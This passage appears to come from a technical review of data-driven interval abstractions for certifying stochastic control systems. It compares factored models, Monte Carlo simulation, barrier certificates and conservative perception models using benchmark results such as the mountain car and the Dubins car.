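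The three benchmarks with large gains are also the only ones with untruncated Gaussian noise, which spreads the successors over many cells. The pendulum has about 196 candidate successors for each cell and input with Gaussian noise, and about 43 with triangular noise. A simple calculation suggests why this spread matters. Suppose each inflated successor is a box one cell wide and the noise covers many cells in a row. The box almost never fits inside a cell and usually touches two, so a cell with probability q gets the interval [0, 2q] even with unlimited data. If the values rise steadily along the row, the adversary can move all the probability into the worse half. A block of three cells with total probability Q gets the interval [2Q/3, 4Q/3], so at least a third of the probability stays in the better half.

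Set-valued models can give even tighter bounds, at least when the user knows the dynamics and the noise distribution. In 2025 experiments, Gracia and Lahijanian measured the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of success. For a three-dimensional unicycle model, the gap was 0.497 with ordinary intervals, 0.490 with blocks and 0.260 with the set-valued model. For a four-room building, it was 0.150 with either intervals or blocks and 0.021 with the set-valued model. The set-valued model of the building took about 6.8 minutes to solve, compared with 1.1 minutes for the interval model.

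The convergence condition in Gracia and Lahijanian's 2026 paper on optimality helps explain the difference. It requires the sets of allowed distributions to shrink towards single distributions as the cells shrink. The paper shows that set-valued models meet this condition. In these models, the adversary can move each piece of probability only among the few cells that its successor set touches. In the calculation with one-cell-wide boxes, an interval model instead lets the adversary move half of the total probability from one side of the noise distribution to the other, however small the cells are.

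Blocks of three cells do not fix this, because the interval is [2Q/3, 4Q/3] at every scale. With m cells per block, the interval is [Q(1 − 1/m), Q(1 + 1/m)], so in this example the adversary's freedom would vanish if the blocks became narrower while containing more and more cells. DARSY offers only interval models and two-layer models. A learned set-valued model would also need estimates of the probabilities of its sets, and a user who has only transitions has no recorded noise from which to read them.

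### One set of intervals per coordinate

Block bounds make the model larger, while factoring makes it much smaller. Suppose a grid has κ slices along each of n axes. If independent noise acts on each coordinate, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of n probabilities, one for the right slice on each axis. In their November 2026 method, Nazeri and colleagues therefore learn intervals only for the slices. They inflate each successor as before, project the resulting box onto each axis, and count the slices that contain or touch the projection. Each starting cell and action then needs nκ intervals instead of κⁿ. With |A| actions and two numbers per interval, the whole model contains

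2κ^(2n)·|A| numbers without factoring,

2nκ^(n+1)·|A| numbers with factoring.

For 30 slices, four dimensions and nine actions, that is about 94 terabytes compared with 14 gigabytes in double precision. The measured savings are smaller because both implementations leave out many transitions. The guarantees below are for 5,000 samples per cell and action at 95% confidence.

| System | Dimensions | Memory, ordinary | Memory, factored | Guarantee, ordinary | Guarantee, factored |
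|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 162 MB | 35 MB | 0.777 | 0.813 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 369 MB | 140 MB | 0.594 | 0.626 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 6.2 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.563 | 0.760 |
| Planar robot | 4 | 80 GB | 3.4 GB | out of memory | 0.788 |

The factored method also built the unicycle model faster, in 192 seconds instead of 371. The ordinary model of the robot was far too large for the test laptop's 18 GB of memory.

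The guarantees improve partly because the adversary chooses from a smaller set of distributions. Suppose each of two coordinates lands in its lower half with probability in [0.4, 0.6], and the robot succeeds if both land in the lower half or both in the upper half. Multiplying the bounds gives each of the four cells the interval [0.16, 0.36]. In an ordinary interval model, the adversary can give both successful cells 0.16, so the guarantee is 0.32. In the factored model, it must choose one probability p for the first coordinate and one q for the second. The probability of success is then p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is at least 0.48.

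Factoring also makes better use of the samples. A cell with probability 0.01 receives about 50 of 5,000 successors, and the standard error of that count is about 14%. If the probability is the product of two slice probabilities of 0.1, each slice receives about 500 successors, with a standard error of about 4%. Even if both estimates are off by one standard error in the same direction, the product is off by only about 9%. Nazeri and colleagues emphasise another advantage, that fewer intervals share the permitted error β. By their formula, this reduces the samples needed for a given interval width by about 23% for the unicycle.

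The problem becomes harder to solve because the adversary's choices for different coordinates multiply each other, so it is no longer linear. Nazeri and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti as showing that value iteration can work directly on the intervals for the coordinates, without writing out the joint probabilities.

One valid way to do this is to handle the coordinates one after another. In the example, the solver first finds the worst distribution of the second coordinate separately for each half of the first. Both halves get the value 0.4, so the guarantee is 0.4. This is above 0.32 but below the exact 0.48 because the adversary can choose the second distribution after seeing where the first coordinate landed. The solver still has to look up the value of every possible successor cell, so a model that takes less memory need not be faster to solve. The paper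 gives construction times but no solving times.

Factoring assumes that the noise in different coordinates is independent. Suppose a gust pushes a drone either up and to the right or down and to the left, each with probability 0.5. Each coordinate on its own is equally likely to increase or decrease, so a factored model would assign probability 0.25 to the drone going up and to the left, which never happens. A certificate based on that model could be wrong. Nazeri and colleagues prove that no factored set contains the true distribution in such a case, however wide its intervals are. Changing coordinates sometimes helps. Here, one axis could run along the gust and the other across it, although rectangular obstacles might then no longer line up with the grid. The unicycle and the planar robot satisfy the assumption easily, since noise affects only the heading of the first and the two position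 coordinates of the second.

Even with independent noise, the argument that an adversary can imitate the real system needs a small change. The imitating adversary averages over the system's possible positions in a cell, and an average of products is generally not a product. The adversary can instead pick one of the allowed products at random at each step. Random choices cannot make the probability of success lower than the worst case, so the lower bound still holds.

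Factoring reduces the number of intervals per starting cell, but not the number of starting cells, which still grows exponentially with the dimension. The planar robot has 810,000 cells and nine actions, or 7.3 million combinations that each need samples. Many of these are redundant because the robot's next horizontal position depends only on its current horizontal position and velocity and on one of the two accelerations, which makes 30 · 30 · 3 = 2,700 combinations. A user who knew which variables affect which could pool samples across the redundant combinations and save memory and data. Nazeri and colleagues leave this for future work.

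## How much data the guarantees need, and how they compare with simulation

The planar robot has 7.3 million combinations of cell and action. At 5,000 samples each, its guarantee of 0.788 took about 36 billion simulated transitions. Sample counts of this size are normal for learned abstractions. Anyone who can simulate 36 billion transitions could also run the finished controller many times and count the failures.

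### What more samples achieve

Badings and colleagues tested DARSY on 13 benchmarks, built from ten systems with one to four state variables. In separate runs, they drew 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 transitions for every cell and input, and kept the confidence level at 99.9%. They also simulated each finished controller 1,000 times. The table gives some of the results for ordinary interval models. The Dubins car is a simple vehicle model whose state is its position and, in the three-dimensional version, its heading.

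| Benchmark | Cells | Bound, 1,000 samples | Bound, 10,000 | Bound, 100,000 | Simulated success, controller from 1,000 samples | Build time, 1,000 and 100,000 samples (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 250,500 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 28 and 1,037 |
| Dubins car, three dimensions | 127,500 | 0.356 | 0.918 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 48 and 3,272 |
| Dubins car, two dimensions, staged task | 900 | 0.474 | 0.937 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1 and 25 |
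| Temperature, three dimensions, safety | 1,728 | 0.712 | 0.966 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 2 and 44 |
| Temperature, four dimensions, safety | 20,736 | 0.617 | 0.958 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 19 and 1,381 |
| Temperature, one dimension, safety | 101 | 0.021 | 0.302 | 0.548 | 0.993 | 1 and 2 |
| Pendulum, Gaussian noise | 40,200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 0.108 | 8 and 225 |

In the first five rows, going from 10,000 to 100,000 samples cuts the gap between the bound and 1 to about a tenth. Leakage to unobserved successors explains most of this. For a task of h steps with M samples per cell and input, leakage alone limits the bound to (β′/2)^(h/M). With 15 steps, this formula gives 0.713, 0.967 and 0.997 for the three-dimensional temperature benchmark, almost exactly the certified values. The mountain-car results fit the same formula if the task takes about 105 steps, although the formula then gives 0.073 instead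 of 0.055 for the smallest sample. The last two rows behave differently because their Gaussian noise is untruncated, which loosens the bounds in a way that more data does not fix.

The mountain car has three inputs, so even the bound of 0.055 uses about 750 million transitions, and the bound of 0.974 uses 75 billion. DARSY produced and counted those 75 billion in 17 minutes on a laptop, which is possible only because the car's equations fit in a few lines. A detailed simulator that needed a millisecond per step would take 2.4 years on one processor for the same 75 billion. A physical machine that supplied ten transitions per second would take 2.4 years to reach even the 0.055 bound, and someone would have to return it to a chosen cell before each transition.

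### Simulating the finished controller

Suppose a controller succeeds in all of n independent simulated runs from one starting state. If its true success probability were below λ, this would happen with probability less than λⁿ. The runs therefore certify, with confidence 1 − β,

λ = β^(1/n).

For 1,000 runs and 99.9% confidence, this is 0.993. The runs that Badings and colleagues used as a check on the mountain car therefore give a better certificate than the abstraction built from 75 billion transitions. If a run takes about 105 steps, the runs needed only around 100,000 transitions in total. This method, usually called Monte Carlo simulation, only needs independent runs under the conditions the certificate is meant to cover. It doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, a partition or noise that is independent from step to step.

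A few failed runs lower the bound from simulation only slightly. In the one-dimensional temperature benchmark, 993 of 1,000 runs stayed safe, which certifies a safety probability of about 0.98, compared with 0.548 from the interval model.

The leakage formula explains why the difference is so large. To certify λ over h steps, simulation needs h · ln(1/β) / ln(1/λ) transitions in total, if no run fails. The abstraction needs at least h · ln(2/β′) / ln(1/λ) transitions for each pair of cell and input. For the mountain car, which has about 750,000 such pairs, each pair needs at least 3.6 times as much data as the whole simulation test.

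### What the abstraction offers in return

An abstraction gives a bound for every starting state, whereas 1,000 runs from one state certify only that state. Drawing a new starting state at random for each run certifies only the average over starting states, and an average of 0.993 is compatible with a controller that always fails from about 1,700 of the mountain car's 250,500 cells. Certifying one state in every cell at 0.974, with the error probability divided among the cells, would take about 735 runs per cell even if none failed. That is roughly 19 billion transitions, a quarter of what the abstraction used, and the other states in each cell would still be untested. A continuity argument could not easily extend the result to those states, because the controller is a table, and neighbouring states on either side of a cell boundary can receive different inputs. Covering every starting state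 is less of an advantage for a drone that always takes off from the same pad.

The abstraction also produces the controller, while simulation can only test an existing one. But designing a good controller can take far less data than getting a useful guarantee. The mountain-car controller built from 1,000 samples per cell and input had a certified success probability of 0.055 and succeeded in every simulated run. An engineer could stop sampling at that point, run 1,000 simulations, and get a certified success probability of 0.993 with a hundredth of the data. This doesn't always work. For the pendulum with Gaussian noise, the controller built from 1,000 samples succeeded in only 10.8% of runs. Adding block bounds left the certified value at zero, but the resulting controller succeeded in 99.7% of runs.

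Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, turn this division of labour into a method. They use an interval model only to suggest a controller, and get the certificate separately:

1. Design a controller from one recorded disturbance trajectory.
2. Test it on all the other trajectories.
3. If it fails on any, add one of those to the design data, design a new controller and test again.
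4. Stop when the controller succeeds on every trajectory that the design did not use.

The certified success probability is calculated from the number of trajectories the design needed, and is higher when it needed fewer, so no data has to be set aside for testing. In the test problem, a drone with six state variables had 64 steps to reach its goal in gusty wind. With 50 disturbance trajectories and 99.2% confidence, the average certified success probability was above 64%, compared with 38% for an interval model whose guarantee depended on its own intervals. The method needs a model or simulator that can replay each recorded disturbance under new controllers, so a list of transitions is not enough.

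Correct intervals hold for every controller, so the designer also needs no fresh data after choosing one. This matters little with a simulator, because another 1,000 runs are easy to produce. Testing 100 candidate controllers and dividing the error probability among them lowers the certificate only from 0.993 to 0.989. The advantage is greater when the data are a fixed record and nobody can run the new controller. Badings and colleagues note that their techniques also apply to such records if the noise in the samples is independent. But the record has to be very large. Even the two-dimensional Dubins car, with 900 cells and 40 inputs, needs 36 million transitions for a bound of 0.474, which would take six weeks to record at ten per second.

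One abstraction can serve several tasks, so the model need not be rebuilt for each one. For the three-dimensional Dubins car, building the model from 100,000 samples took about 55 minutes, while solving models built from smaller datasets for a staged task took under three minutes. Reuse works only if the new task's regions line up with the existing cells. DARSY adds grid lines along the edges of the labelled regions, so its benchmark of a point mass pushed along a line has 2,704 cells for one task and 2,808 for another.

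Simulation is the better choice when a controller already exists, the starting state or its distribution is known, and the disturbances follow a fixed probability distribution that the simulator reproduces. The 13 DARSY benchmarks all have a fast simulator and a fixed starting state, so even the tightest abstractions seem to add little to a certificate for that one state. Abstraction is easier to justify when the guarantee has to cover every starting state, or disturbances that follow no probability distribution.

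### Barrier certificates learned from data

A barrier certificate bounds the probability of danger with a single function B of the state. In its simplest form for random systems, B must satisfy four conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere,
- B(x) ≤ η at every starting state,
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state,
- the expected value of B after one step from a safe state x is at most B(x) + c.

The probability of reaching the unsafe set within T steps is then at most η + c·T. If we stop the system when it first becomes unsafe, the expected value of B grows by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most η + c·T. This expected value is also at least the probability that the system has become unsafe, because B is at least 1 on the unsafe set.

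The bound depends heavily on the choice of function. For example, consider the system x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k), where w(k) is normal noise with standard deviation 0.5 and a state is unsafe if it is 5 or more away from zero. The function x²/25 satisfies the conditions with c = 0.01, so starting from x = 0, the bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state rises to 1 after 100 steps and is useless. The function e^(x² − 25) also satisfies the conditions, and its bound over the same 100 steps is below one in a billion.

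Samari and colleagues point out that if a search finds no suitable function, the user learns nothing about whether the system is safe. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* makes a similar objection to a method based on barrier functions, which may fail to find a barrier function even if one exists. An interval model always produces a bound, though the bound may be zero.

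When the dynamics are unknown, the expected value in the fourth condition can't be computed. The usual remedy, described by Samari and colleagues, is to replace it with an average over sampled successors plus a safety margin, typically from Chebyshev's inequality. The margin adds to c at every step, so a margin of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound over 100 steps. For a function capped at 1, achieving that margin with 99.9% confidence can take 250 million noise samples at a single state. The conditions must also hold between the sampled states. Methods that use a Lipschitz constant for this need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, even though they avoid a grid of cells. Most of the learned certificates for random systems in the survey cover only a finite number of steps. Several older methods require the user to fix the form of B in advance, but a 2025 method by Taheri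 and Zamani trains neural networks for both the certificate and the controller.

Barrier methods work well when the dynamics are known and only the noise is unknown. Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems*, search for a piecewise linear barrier B by solving a linear programme built from noise samples. For a three-dimensional Dubins car over ten steps, they certified a safety probability of 0.999 in about six minutes. For a pendulum whose dynamics were a neural network, the certified probability rose from 0.344 with 120 regions to 0.995 with 480. This method also partitions the state space, though more coarsely than an interval model usually does.

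The simplest example shows how loose a barrier's bound can be. A one-dimensional system starts within 0.5 of zero, drifts by at most 0.05 per step with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and must stay within 2.5 of zero for ten steps. The system is practically certain to succeed, but the barrier certified a probability of 0.508.

### Neural controllers, learned perception and AI agents

A neural-network controller becomes part of the unknown dynamics, but the Lipschitz or kernel assumption must then hold for the system and controller together, and this is hard to check for a large network.

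Cameras pose a different problem, because partitioning the space of all images is infeasible. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by learning only how often a detector detects an obstacle from each part of the state space. Its example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes when the detector reports it. Engineers can model the car and the braking rule by conventional means. For the detector, the method divides the state space into bins, computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, and widens the interval to allow for variation within the bin. It estimates this variation by fitting a logistic curve to all the data.

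One test used an artificial detector whose detection probability fell with distance along a logistic curve, from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres. A bin covering this range has an average detection probability of about 0.5 if the data are spread evenly, and the method widens the interval by 0.24 on each side. With unlimited data, the result is about [0.26, 0.74], which contains the true probabilities but is twice as wide as necessary. For a car starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the range of safety probabilities computed with this widening contained the simulated value for every bin width. Without the widening, it did so only for very narrow bins. Cleaveland and colleagues also applied the method to YOLO11, a neural-network object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA, and report that their models were conservative in practice.

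The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. The artificial detector was very unlikely to violate this assumption because its true curve was logistic. Cleaveland and colleagues say that the assumption largely held in their case studies and leave a theoretical analysis of it to future work.

Judging from the model's structure, a more serious weakness would be errors that persist from one image to the next. If the detection interval is [0.4, 0.6] and the car takes ten images, the adversary can make the detector miss all ten with probability at most 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. But if fog blinds the detector throughout half of all approaches and the detector works perfectly in the rest, the detection frequency is 0.5, within the interval, and the probability of missing all ten is also 0.5. Simulating whole approaches, with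 the weather drawn at random each time, would reveal this.

There seems to be little work on learned interval models for AI agents that act through language or software. The method would need a short list of state variables that determine what such an agent does next, and a bound on how much its behaviour can differ between similar states, but neither is available for a language model.

### When the simulator is wrong or conditions change

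More simulated data cannot correct an error in the simulator. Suppose that, from every state, the simulator's probability for any event in the next step is within ε of the real machine's. One can then run the two side by side so that they separate with probability at most ε per step. Over h steps, their success probabilities differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^h.

For ε = 0.001 and 105 steps, this is 0.10. A certified bound of 0.974 from an abstraction then falls to 0.874 for the machine, and a bound of 0.993 from simulation falls to 0.893. A per-step error of 0.001 would be hard to detect, but it can lower the bound by nearly four times the gap of 0.026 that remained between the certified bound and 1 after 75 billion transitions.

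Tests on the machine itself avoid this problem because they require no assumptions about a simulator. If a hundred runs all succeed, the probability of success is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, or at least 0.970 with 95% confidence. A hundred runs are feasible where collecting hundreds of millions of physical transitions is not, but a failed test may destroy the machine, so engineers would want good simulated results first.

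An abstraction has an advantage over simulation if conditions can change during a run. For example, an engineer can sample transitions at several wind strengths, use another Lipschitz constant to account for the strengths in between, and make each interval wide enough for all of them. The guarantee then holds however the wind varies within that range. Simulation would require a probability distribution over wind histories, or a way to find the worst history.

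The intervals can also be used to check the machine during operation. In the mountain-car model with 100,000 samples, if no sample for a given cell and input left the candidate cells, the upper bound on the probability of leaving them is about 0.00025. If this bound holds for every cell-input pair in use, the probability of five such exits in 1,000 steps is below one in 100,000, so observing them would be strong evidence that the machine no longer behaves like the simulator.
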